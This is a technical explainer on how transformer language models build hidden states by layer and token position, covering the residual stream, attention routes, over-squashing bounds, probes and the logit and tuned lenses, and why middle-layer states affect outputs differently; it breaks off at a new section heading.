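# Hidden states by layer and token position in language models, and why those in the middle layers affect the output differently

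## The grid of hidden states inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that processes all the pieces of a text in parallel through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a vector for each piece of text, a list of several thousand numbers called a hidden state. A run of the model therefore produces a grid of hidden states, with the text along one side and the layers along the other. Researchers studying how a model produces its answer do much of their work on this grid. They read properties from the states, replace some states with others, and check how the output changes.

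### From text to columns

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token is often a whole word, though it can also be part of one, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, has 128,256 of them, as the settings in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) show. It has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states consists of 4,096 numbers. These dimensions are ordinary for a model of its size, and the seven-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025) has the same ones.

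The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector called the token's embedding. This embedding is h(i, 0), the bottom of the column, where h(i, l) is the hidden state at position i after layer l. In the older GPT-2 models, the bottom state also includes a second vector that encodes the position. Llama models bring in position later, inside attention, so the word "Italy" starts as the same 4,096 numbers wherever it appears in the text, and all differences between its occurrences come from the layers above.

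### What one layer adds

Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also "feed-forward network") transforms each position's state on its own. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

h(i, l) = h(i, l-1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

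Here a(i, l) is the output of attention and m(i, l) the output of the MLP. The two terms take different inputs:

- a(i, l) depends on h(1, l-1), h(2, l-1), and so on up to h(i, l-1): the states one layer down, at the current position and every position before it.
- m(i, l) depends only on h(i, l-1) + a(i, l): the current position's own state, with attention's contribution already in it.

Some models compute attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP works from h(i, l-1) without that layer's attention output. Most models also rescale a state to a standard size before either part uses it. Neither variation changes which positions each part can use. The standard equations in *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) still apply attention over positions 1 to t and the feed-forward part to position t alone.

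Attention does its work through heads, small units that run in parallel; Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them in each layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the calculation in one notation. A head multiplies the current position's state by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the states at all positions up to the current one by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of the head's width (128 numbers in this model), and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, which a fourth matrix brings back to full width. Summed over heads:

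a(i, l) = Σ over heads Σ over j ≤ i of w(i, j) · h(j, l-1) · W_V · W_O

where w(i, j) is the weight that the head at position i gives to position j, and W_V and W_O are its value and output matrices. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that this splits into two independent matters. Queries and keys settle which positions a head copies from. The value and output matrices settle what it copies.

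The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask. It sets the attention weight on every later position to zero, so the state at position 3 never contains anything from position 4. The mask is needed because the model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. Without the mask, it could copy the answer from the next column.

The MLP is simpler. One matrix widens the state (to 14,336 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B), a nonlinear function transforms each number, and a second matrix reduces the result back to 4,096 numbers.

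Because each layer adds to the old state and leaves it in the sum, the top of a column is a total of everything below it:

h(i, L) = h(i, 0) + [a(i, 1) + m(i, 1)] + … + [a(i, L) + m(i, L)]

With L = 32 layers, the final hidden state is the sum of 65 vectors, one embedding and 64 outputs. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative. The same researchers saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads remove information this way. The state after layer 16 therefore holds what the first 16 layers have added and not removed, rather than the output of layer 16 alone.

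Some recent models depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them with a matrix at every layer. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a scheme in which each part of a layer takes a mixture of earlier outputs, using learned weights, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a working model that applies this scheme in blocks of four layers. In such models, "the hidden state at layer 16" needs a more careful definition. Much of the experimental work studies GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, which use the plain sum.

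### From the top of the last column to the next token

To predict the next token, the model multiplies the top state at the final position, h(T, L) for a prompt of T tokens, by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top states at earlier positions also yield predictions, so h(3, L) gives probabilities for the fourth token. Training uses the predictions from all positions at once. When the model is answering a prompt, the earlier predictions are useless because the prompt already contains the tokens they predict, and earlier positions affect the next token only through attention.

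Once the software has picked a token, that token becomes a new column and the process repeats. The earlier columns don't need to be recalculated, because the causal mask prevents them from depending on the new token. *Cartridges* (2025) explains that this lets the model store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it adds one token at a time, each time reading the entire cache and appending one entry per layer.

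Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the formula for the size of the KV cache. In Llama-3-8B, each token takes up 2 (a key and a value) × 32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes, or 131,072 bytes, about 0.13 megabytes. There are 8 key-value heads rather than the 32 heads mentioned above because groups of four heads share their keys and values. The picture of a grid tends to hide that a later token has no direct access to an earlier token's state. At each layer it gets a key of 1,024 numbers and a value of 1,024 numbers, both computed from the earlier token's state of 4,096 numbers.

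The top state of a column never enters the cache, because there is no layer above to use it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the model compresses this vector into one token, which can carry at most log₂(vocabulary size) bits. For Llama-3.1-8B that is just under 17 bits, compared with 65,536 bits for the state itself at the usual 16 bits per number.

Models also differ in how far back attention reaches and in how much detail. In Olmo 3, three out of every four layers attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek-V4 merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, so a later token often gets a blend of several columns. Neither difference matters for a short prompt in a standard model.

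### A six-token prompt

If each word is one token, the prompt "The capital city of Italy is" has six columns of hidden states. (Many models also put a special marker at the front, which would add a seventh.) In a 32-layer model, each column has 33 states, one for the embedding and one for each layer. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) counts the same way when it lists Llama-3-8B as having 33 layers of 4,096 dimensions. Six columns of 33 make 198 states, or 811,008 numbers at 4,096 per state.

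"Italy" is the fifth token. Its column starts at h(5, 0), the table entry for the word. In layer 1, attention adds a mixture of what its heads copied from "The", "capital", "city", "of" and "Italy" itself. The MLP then transforms the sum and adds its own output, which gives h(5, 1). Another 31 layers repeat these steps to produce h(5, 32). By then the column can also hold context from earlier tokens, such as the fact that the sentence is about Italy's capital. It cannot hold information from "is", because that token comes later. The unembedding matrix would turn h(5, 32) into a prediction of the sixth token, but this isn't needed because the sixth token is already in the text.

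The model's answer is read from column 6, whose bottom state is the embedding of "is", so information about Italy must reach it from column 5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens in layer 20. A head forms its query from h(6, 19), which matches the key from h(5, 19) better than the other five keys, so position 5 gets a weight of 0.6. The head multiplies the value from h(5, 19) by 0.6, adds the smaller contributions from the other positions, and multiplies the total by its output matrix. The result and the outputs of the other 31 heads add up to a(6, 20), which is one of the terms in the sum for h(6, 20). Attention copies information without removing it from column 5, so from layer 20 on both columns contain information about Italy. If the model answers correctly, the remaining twelve layers turn the state in column 6 into one from which the unembedding matrix gives "Rome" the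 highest score.

Meng and colleagues drew the computation as such a grid, with layers running from left to right and tokens from top to bottom, and treated it as a causal graph. In a causal graph, each variable is a node, with an arrow to every variable that depends on it directly. Researchers in medicine or economics have to justify each arrow with data, but here the program determines the arrows. An experimenter can also set any node to any value, let the model recompute everything downstream, and compare the outputs. The graph does not show how strong each arrow is, which has to be measured for each prompt. For example, an arrow leads from h(2, 7) to h(6, 8) in every run on this prompt, whether the heads of layer 8 put nearly all their weight on "capital" or almost none.

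### Middle layers and relative depth

The three original Llama 3 models have 32, 80 and 126 layers, so layer numbers alone are of little use for comparing models. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, gives a common scale on which layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 are both at 0.5. The middle layers are roughly those with a relative depth between 0.25 and 0.75, or about layers 8 to 24 in a 32-layer model.

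Papers differ on which layers count as the middle. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) defines the middle as relative positions 0.35 to 0.70, or about layers 12 to 22 of 32. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) divides the 32 layers into thirds, while *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) counts every layer except the first and last, or 30 of 32. Layer 9 of 32 is therefore a middle layer under some definitions and an early layer under others, so two papers can appear to disagree about "middle layers" when their results come from different layers.

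Layer numbering also differs. Some authors number the layers from 0 and divide each layer's number by the total number of layers minus one, so that the first layer falls at 0 and the last at 1. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses this formula and warns that two layers at the same relative depth in different models do not necessarily perform the same computation. The warning applies to any formula for relative depth.

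### The same replacement, two outcomes

An experiment in *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) shows how much the layer matters. The researchers gave three 32-layer models questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" At one chosen layer, they replaced the state of "Italy" with the state that the same model had computed for "France" at that layer in another prompt. The replacement changed the answer to "Paris" in the lower layers but had no effect in the top third, where the models still answered "Rome". This shift came about two thirds of the way up, near the upper edge of the middle layers. A state that determines the answer at one layer can therefore have no effect on it a few layers later, even though the model keeps computing states at that position up to the last layer.

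## What the wiring implies about each state's influence

In measurements on three trained models, replacing "Italy" stopped working about two thirds of the way up. Part of this pattern follows from the architecture alone, so it holds for every transformer of the plain design, trained or not. To illustrate, suppose a model with 32 layers correctly completes "Marie Curie was born in" with Warsaw and "Pierre Curie was born in" with Paris. Suppose also that each word is one token, so the prompts differ only in their first token.

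### Which states can reach the next token

Since attention works from the states one layer down, a later position can use what "Curie" contains after layer 16 only in layer 17 or above. Wang and colleagues write the set of earlier-position states that can enter the computation of h(t, l) as

R(t, l) = {(t′, l′) : t′ < t and l′ < l}

In the grid, a state's inputs are the lower-layer states in earlier columns and, through the residual stream, the lower states in its own column.

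The example prompt has 5 × 33 = 165 states, and the prediction comes from h(5, 32). The formula gives 4 × 32 = 128 states at earlier positions, and the last column adds its own 33, so 161 states can affect the prediction. The other four are the top states of "Marie", "Curie", "was" and "born". An experimenter can replace any of these four with random numbers without changing the next token. Later tokens will not change either, because top states never enter the cache.

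Read in reverse, the same formula gives the states that h(i, l) can affect, which are those at position i or later in layers above l. For "Curie" after layer 16, this is a block of 4 positions by 16 layers, or 64 states. The block loses one row of 4 states with each layer, leaving 4 states after layer 31 and none after layer 32.

The model must therefore compute information early enough for later layers to use it. If it derives "Warsaw" at the "Curie" position only in layer 28, the final position can read it in layer 29 at the earliest, and four layers remain to turn it into a prediction. Wang and colleagues call such information "depth-frozen", because it can return to the first layer only as a generated token. They trained a model that feeds each top-layer state back into the next input, which lets each state draw on all layers of all earlier positions.

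The deadline applies separately to each new token. Once the model has produced "Warsaw", that token becomes column 6, which starts at the bottom layer and can read the low layers of "Curie" again. A state that can no longer affect the prediction of one token may still affect the next, so anyone describing a state's influence has to specify which token's prediction they mean.

Layer 17 takes all its input from the row of five states after layer 16. If an experimenter replaces all five with the states from the "Pierre" run, every later computation is the same as in that run, and so is the output. A complete row determines the output at every layer. Only the way influence is divided among its positions changes with depth, and at the top the final position has all of it.

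### Counting the routes

How does influence get from an earlier column to the last one? Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, treat attention as a directed graph in which information travels along paths, with one step per layer. In the grid, a route climbs one layer at a time and at each layer either stays in its column or jumps to a later one. Suppose k attention layers remain above a state and the final position is m positions to the right. A route then has to divide m positions of sideways movement among k layers, some of which may get none. The number of ways to do this is the binomial coefficient

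C(m + k − 1, m)

From "Curie" to "in", m is 3. After layer 28 there are four layers left and C(6, 3) = 20 routes. One layer higher there are 10, then 4, then 1, and after layer 32 there are 0. The full column starts at 5,984 routes from the embedding and is down to 816 halfway up. (This treats all the heads of a layer as one. Counting them separately would give each jump 32 versions.)

Most of these routes are indirect. Of the 20 routes from layer 28, 4 go from "Curie" to "in" in a single jump, and the other 16 pass through "was", "born" or both. In *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, Lee and Clark (2026) call the indirect paths between two tokens their runway. They point out that the destination token directly controls only the single jump. Here, "in" can give "was" more or less weight, but it cannot separate the part of "was" that came from "Curie". So an experimenter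 who replaces "Curie" at a high layer leaves any earlier copies in "was" and "born" unchanged.

### Why a count is not a strength

Routes do not count equally, because what passes along a route shrinks or grows at each step. The attention weights at each position also sum to one, so extra routes only divide up the same total. A state halfway up the "Curie" column therefore need not have about a seventh of the influence of the column's embedding, as it would if each route counted equally.

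The simplest case is a model that has not learned anything. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, starts from the fact that an untrained model's queries and keys are unrelated, so position i gives roughly equal weight, 1/i, to itself and each position before it. If M is the matrix of these weights and I the identity matrix, which leaves every state in place, one layer acts like

N = (1 − α) I + α M

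where α is the share of attention in the mix and the rest is the residual stream. The summed weight of all routes across k layers is then an entry of N multiplied by itself k times. With α set to one half, take "Curie" after layer 30, which has four routes left:

- Stay in layer 31, then jump to "in" in layer 32: 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075.
- Jump to "in" in layer 31, then stay there: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.
- Go through "was": 0.167 × 0.1 = 0.017.
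- Go through "born": 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.0125.

The total is 0.16. The same calculation for the last five rows of the grid gives the following, with the single route straight up the final column for comparison.

| States after layer | Routes from "Curie" to "in" | Their summed weight | Weight of the one route up the "in" column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 29 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
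| 31 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Twenty routes together have about twice the weight of one. After layer 30, the final position's only route outweighs all four from "Curie" combined. Each row of the full matrix sums to one, so the final position gains whatever weight the earlier positions lose at higher layers. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) states the general version for input tokens, which is that the final position's sensitivity to a token is at most a constant times one entry in a matrix whose rows sum to one.

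### The over-squashing theorem

A trained transformer is more complicated than this, with MLPs, normalization and unequal attention weights. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved a bound that takes these into account. They borrowed the term over-squashing from research on graph neural networks, where it means the loss of information when the content of many nodes has to fit into one vector of fixed size. The quantity they bound is sensitivity, the derivative of one vector with respect to another. It measures how far the final position's top state moves, after normalization, when the embedding at position i changes slightly:

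sensitivity ≤ C · Σ over routes Π over steps s

Each step in a route has a factor s. If the route jumps from position j to a later position j′, s is w(j′, j)/β, where w is the attention weight in that layer and β stands for the effect of normalization. If the route stays at position j, s is w(j, j)/β + 1, where the 1 comes from the residual stream.

The proof bounds the effect of a small change one layer at a time. A change at position j reaches position j′ through attention, which scales it by at most s. The MLP at j′ can then amplify it by at most a constant σ, and the residual stream around the MLP adds the unamplified change to the result. A layer therefore multiplies the change by at most s · (σ/β₂ + 1), where β₂ is the MLP's normalization constant. The chain rule multiplies these factors along each route and sums the products over all routes. The MLP factors are the same for every route,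 so Barbero and colleagues collect them in the constant C.

Barbero and colleagues simplify the derivation by treating the attention weights as independent of the input and normalization as division by a constant. In a real model, a change at "Curie" also changes its key, and therefore how much attention it receives. They also leave the value and output matrices out of the notation. They say the derivation would still work without the two assumptions, but the formula would be much messier.

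The theorem gives an upper bound, so it can show that a state has little influence but not that it has a lot. Contributions along different routes can cancel, leaving the actual influence below the bound. The constant C is also very large. If every MLP factor were 2, their product in a 32-layer model would be more than four billion. Since C is the same for all tokens, the bound is better suited to comparing positions than to predicting the size of an effect.

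Barbero and colleagues use the bound that way to explain a test of Google's Gemini 1.5, in which they asked the model to copy a single digit from a long string. The model copied a zero at the start of a row of ones much better than a zero at the end, where it began to fail at about 300 digits. This result fits the bound, because early tokens have many more routes to the output. However, the test doesn't measure sensitivity, and the long run of identical digits causes separate problems.

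### From input tokens to states higher up

The theorem covers only embeddings, the bottom row of the grid, but Lee and Clark extend it to a state at any layer and position. With r layers between that state and the one it influences, their bound is a constant to the power r times one entry of the product of (I + A) over those layers, where A is a layer's matrix of attention weights. That entry is again a sum over weighted routes, which now start at the chosen state. The first factor shrinks as r does, so a comparison of layer 8 with layer 24 in one column reflects both how much of the state still reaches later positions through attention and how much the r layers could amplify any change.

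*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) uses the actual derivatives of each layer as step factors, so it includes changes in the attention weights instead of assuming that attention is fixed. It scores every state by how sensitive the next-token prediction is to that state. The score is exactly zero when no route leads from the state to the prediction, and small when all the routes are weak.

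They also found that influence depends on the direction of the change. They altered hidden states by equal amounts along directions their theory marks as sensitive or insensitive. At almost every layer, changes in the sensitive directions did orders of magnitude more damage. The number of sensitive directions grew with depth but stayed far below the width of the hidden state. So a state has no single amount of influence, and the effect of replacing one state with another depends on whether they differ in directions the higher layers use.

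These sensitivities describe the effects of small changes. Replacing a state with one from another prompt is a large change that can redirect attention, so the derivative may not predict its effect.

### Do weighted routes match real models?

Tests of the route calculation have mostly compared input tokens. Wu and colleagues proved that in a model made of attention alone, the first token's share of the final state approaches 100% as layers are added. Real models don't behave like this. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) put the residual stream back in, estimating its strength for each layer. They compared the predicted influence of each input position with its measured influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average gap between the two profiles fell from 0.62 with attention alone to 0.09 with the residual stream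 included. The gap is the distance one would have to shift the influence to turn one profile into the other.

That is good evidence that weighted routes describe averages over many texts. It is weaker evidence about a single prompt, and it is not direct evidence about states in the middle layers. Attention weights can also overstate a route's influence. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes attention sinks, which are early tokens that attract a lot of attention but have small value vectors. A route through such a token has a high attention weight but transmits almost nothing. For models that encode position the way Llama does, Herasimchyk and colleagues partly address this by including the value and output matrices in their weights.

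Much of this literature is about a weakness called "lost in the middle", in which models tend to use information in the middle of a long prompt less well than information at the beginning or end. The theory of routes helps to explain this, since early tokens have many routes and the last ones have a strong residual stream. But the weakness concerns token position, the horizontal axis of the grid, and gives no reason to expect anything special of the middle layers.

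### Gathering and reading

The weights of the routes cannot by themselves explain a peak in the middle of a column. In the table above, the influence of "Curie" only falls over the last layers. The weights don't account for how much information a state has to transmit. "Curie" has the same embedding in both prompts, so putting the embedding from the "Pierre" run into the "Marie" run changes nothing. The state becomes useful for telling the two people apart only after attention has copied the first name into it.

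This suggests an account with two factors. It is reasoning from the wiring, not an experimental finding:

influence of h(i, l) ≈ (share gathered by layer l) × (share still to be read above layer l)

The share gathered is the part of the relevant information that the state already contains. The share still to be read is the part of the column's eventual effect on the output that depends on reading above layer l. If the final position has already copied the first name, changing "Curie" will not remove it. Here is the product for the "Curie" column, with invented numbers:

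| State of "Curie" after layer | Gathered | Still to be read | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 32 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 12 of 32 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 20 of 32 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 32 of 32 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The top state contains the most information but has no influence. The state after layer 4 contains little information, though it is available to every later layer. Influence peaks at layer 12, even though the calculation treats the middle layers the same as the others.

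Only the zero at the top comes from the architecture. The other values and the position of the peak depend on the model. If the final position did most of its reading later, making the second factor 1.0, 1.0, 0.95 and 0, the products would be 0.2, 0.6, 0.855 and 0, with the peak at layer 20. If a model gathered the first name in its first two layers and read it in the next two, the peak would be far below the middle.

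The formula is also only a rough approximation. Several layers may read the same information, so blocking one of them has little effect and the shares don't simply add up. Information can also be present in a form that no attention head in a later layer picks up, and a later layer can remove what an earlier one gathered. The formula is mainly useful for predicting how influence changes across the layers of a column, a pattern that differs between columns.

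### Columns without a middle peak

The embedding of "Marie", the token that differs between the prompts, already contains the whole difference. Replacing it with the embedding of "Pierre" turns one prompt into the other, so the model must give the same answer as for Pierre. The share gathered is therefore 1.0 from the start, and only the share still to be read can vary. With the same invented numbers as before, the effect would be 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0. The fall may come quite early, since the lowest layers may already copy the first name to "Curie", the next token. The exchange of "Italy" for "France" was an experiment of this kind, and its effect also started at its maximum and later fell.

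Unlike earlier positions, the final position can affect the prediction without passing information to a later column. The model computes its prediction directly from h(5, 32), so replacing that state with the one from the "Pierre" run reproduces the "Pierre" output exactly. The final position's influence starts at zero, because "in" has the same embedding in both prompts, and persists to the top layer.

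The wiring therefore fixes both ends of every column for this pair of prompts:

| Column | Replacing the embedding | In between | Replacing the top state |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie" (the changed token) | full effect | falls | no effect |
| "Curie", "was", "born" | no effect | any effect must appear here | no effect |
| "in" (final position) | no effect | rises | full effect |

The middle row of this table shows the strongest claim about middle peaks that the architecture supports. If a column starts and ends at zero and has any effect, the effect must peak somewhere in between, which could be at layer 3 or layer 30. The column could also have no effect, if the final position gets its information directly from "Marie".

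Many experiments use prompts that differ in more than one token. If the second prompt had been about Albert Einstein, the embeddings of "Curie" and "Einstein" would have differed too, and each would have contained part of the difference between the prompts. The curve for the surname would then have started above zero, and could still have risen to a peak before it fell. The choice of prompts alone can change the shape of the curve.

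### What the theory leaves open

The wiring doesn't determine the layer at which a trained model's attention heads copy information from earlier tokens. Two models with identical wiring could both answer "Warsaw", one using heads in layer 9 to copy from "Curie" and the other using heads in layer 27. Both would have the same reachable set and the same number of routes. Their weights would differ, but one has to run the models to find which heads do the copying.

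The architecture does not imply that an earlier column loses its influence before the top. Wu and colleagues stress that softmax cannot remove an arrow from the graph, because its weights are always positive. Based on the wiring alone, "Curie" could still matter after layer 31, through the one remaining route. In models with limited attention windows, an earlier state can lose its influence at a lower layer. If every layer attended only to the latest 4,096 tokens, a state 10,000 positions back would need at least three layers to reach the final position. In a mixed design like Olmo 3's, one full-attention layer above the state is enough.

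Chowdhury compared untrained and trained versions of a Qwen2 model with 24 layers and half a billion parameters, which gives an idea of how much of the pattern of influence is learned. In the untrained version, the formula for equal attention predicted the relative influence of input positions almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The trained version kept the broad shape, with high influence at both ends of the text, but had sharp spikes at particular places. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from unrelated documents, spikes appeared at the joins in the trained version but not in the untrained one.

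Training also encourages earlier states to be useful to later tokens, and it could similarly concentrate the transfer of information between them in a few layers. If replacing an earlier token's state in an ordinary transformer with a short prompt stops affecting the output at a layer far below the top, the model has learned to finish transferring information from that state by that layer.

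## What can be read from states at different layers

A model's architecture does not determine what its states contain at each layer after training. The simplest way to find out is to run the model, save the hidden states at every layer and token position, and try to predict something from them. Researchers have tried to predict properties of the text, the next token, tokens further ahead, and which texts resemble each other. The best layer to use depends heavily on which of these they predict.

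### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from a hidden state. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a 32-layer model's state for a country name contains the country's continent:

1. Write several hundred prompts like "The capital city of Italy is" and label each country "Europe" or "elsewhere".
2. Run the model on every prompt and save the state at the country's position after, say, layer 16.
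3. Find 4,096 weights w and a constant b such that w · h + b is positive for European countries and negative for the others. The model's own weights stay as they are.
4. Measure the accuracy on countries that were not in the training set.
5. Repeat for the other layers, with a new w and b for each.

Like most probes, this one is linear. It assumes that the property corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, so it can fail if the model encodes continents nonlinearly.

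A probe can also score well by memorizing its training data. With 4,096 weights it can fit almost any yes-or-no labels on 4,000 states, even random ones, so its accuracy on the training examples means nothing. Testing on new examples helps only if the words are new too. If "Italy" appears in both sets, the probe can memorize that "Italy" goes with "Europe", even from the embedding alone. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks, which researchers use to detect this. They give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe does as well on the random labels as on the real ones, it is probably memorizing words.

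Differences in vocabulary cause a similar problem. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished two tasks with 100% accuracy at every one of the 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. The tasks used different words (one had "left", "right" and "forward"), so the result doesn't show which layer matters.

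### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took states from the middle of GPT-2 and multiplied them by the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model itself applies only to top states. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at that layer. Since the top state is the sum of h(i, l) and everything the higher layers add, the two calculations compare as follows:

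model: norm(h(i, l) + [a(i, l+1) + m(i, l+1)] + … + [a(i, L) + m(i, L)]) · W_U

logit lens: norm(h(i, l)) · W_U

Here norm is the rescaling before the unembedding. The lens therefore sets all contributions from later layers to zero, including what attention would have copied from other positions.

In a GPT-2 model with 48 layers, the lowest layers gave nonsense or simple predictions, often of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually among the top candidates, and the later layers mostly changed their order. Some final predictions emerged much later. For example, in a text that repeated the words "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

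The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work, because a model could rotate its states at every layer and still compute the same output, as nostalgebraist pointed out. The lens would then produce nonsense. Neighbouring layers probably use similar coordinates because of the residual stream, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the coordinates drift with depth. In the open models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often gave the input token itself as its top prediction in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

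Their tuned lens corrects for the drift by transforming the state first:

tuned lens: norm(A_l · h(i, l) + b_l) · W_U

The tuned lens uses a matrix A_l and a vector b_l, trained separately for each layer to match the model's own final prediction rather than the correct answer. It predicted the next token much better than the logit lens. But a matrix trained to reproduce the final output can learn some of what the higher layers do, and so "skip ahead" of the state it is meant to describe. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) attributes this criticism to the developers of a newer method, the Jacobian lens. As *U-Space* (2026) explains, the logit lens treats the remaining layers as if they left the state unchanged, while the Jacobian lens replaces them with their average derivative over many texts. The Jacobian lens also counts effects on later positions. Anthropic, which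 makes the Claude models, describes the result as a pattern for each word that makes Claude more likely to say that word at some later point.

At earlier positions, the logit lens can therefore miss information that the model uses later. In the column for "Italy", it reads each state as a prediction of the next token, which is "is". It could show "is" at every layer above the middle without revealing the information that later helps produce "Rome".

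### Middle layers as summaries of a text

Many applications, such as search, need one vector per text, and developers have usually taken it from the final layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which include classifying texts, clustering them, and ranking them by relevance. The models included ordinary transformers (Pythia and Llama 3), the encoder BERT (in which each token can use the tokens on both sides), and Mamba (which has no attention). In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain in accuracy ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often around mid-depth.

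Picking the best layer after seeing the scores slightly favours intermediate layers, because there are many of them and only one final layer. This could explain some of a 2% gain, but hardly a 16% gain.

To explain the pattern, Skean and colleagues computed seven measures at each layer:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Prompt entropy | how widely the states of one text's tokens spread over different directions |
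| Dataset entropy | the same for the average states of many texts |
| Effective rank | roughly how many directions the states occupy |
| Curvature | how sharply the path from one token's state to the next turns |
| InfoNCE, LiDAR, DiME | whether a text and a slightly altered copy, for example with swapped characters, get similar states that differ from those of other texts |

The entropy measures start from a matrix Z with one state per row. If λ_1, λ_2 and so on are the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, and p_j is the share of λ_j in their total, then

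S = −Σ p_j log p_j

For a six-token prompt, S is 0 if all six states point the same way. It reaches its maximum, log 6 (about 1.79), if they are equally long and at right angles to each other.

In Pythia, prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered, while BERT showed little of this pattern. An image model that predicts one patch after another had the same dip and performed best at its middle layers, whereas four other vision models kept improving up to the last layer. Skean and colleagues conclude that training to predict the next item creates a bottleneck. In their account, the middle layers discard low-level detail but keep enough meaning to tell texts apart, while the final layer becomes too specialized in predicting the next token. All seven measures were strongly associated with task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M, but this is weak evidence of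 a cause because many things change together from layer to layer.

### One very large state

The entropy dip has a more specific explanation. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced it to the state of the first token, usually a special marker. In the middle layers this state can grow to thousands of times the length of the others. They proved that the largest eigenvalue of ZZᵀ is at least

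M + αR

where M is the squared length of the first state, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others align with the first. Take a text of 100 tokens whose first state is 1,000 times as long as each of the rest. M is then about 10,000 times R, so a single direction accounts for at least 99.99% of the total even if α is zero. The entropy is close to zero, however varied the other 99 states are.

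In Llama-3-8B, removing what the first layer's MLP added to the first token kept that token's state at an ordinary size, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. This is good evidence that the first token's large state causes the dip. It also weakens the compression account, because low entropy is no longer evidence that the states of ordinary tokens have lost detail. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still regard the large state as the model's way of compressing information, and think that tasks like classification benefit from it. Their ablation doesn't settle whether mid-depth states would be worse summaries without the large state.

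The mid-depth advantage persisted in larger models on the same 32 tasks. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of depth, 10% to 20% above the early and late layers. Linear probes and the logit lens were also applied to the same hidden states from multiple-choice science questions. Probe accuracy peaked in that same range and then fell, while logit lens accuracy stayed flat until about half depth and then rose towards the final layers. A probe can learn any direction that separates the answers, but the logit lens works only once the information is in the form the unembedding matrix uses.

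### Tokens further ahead

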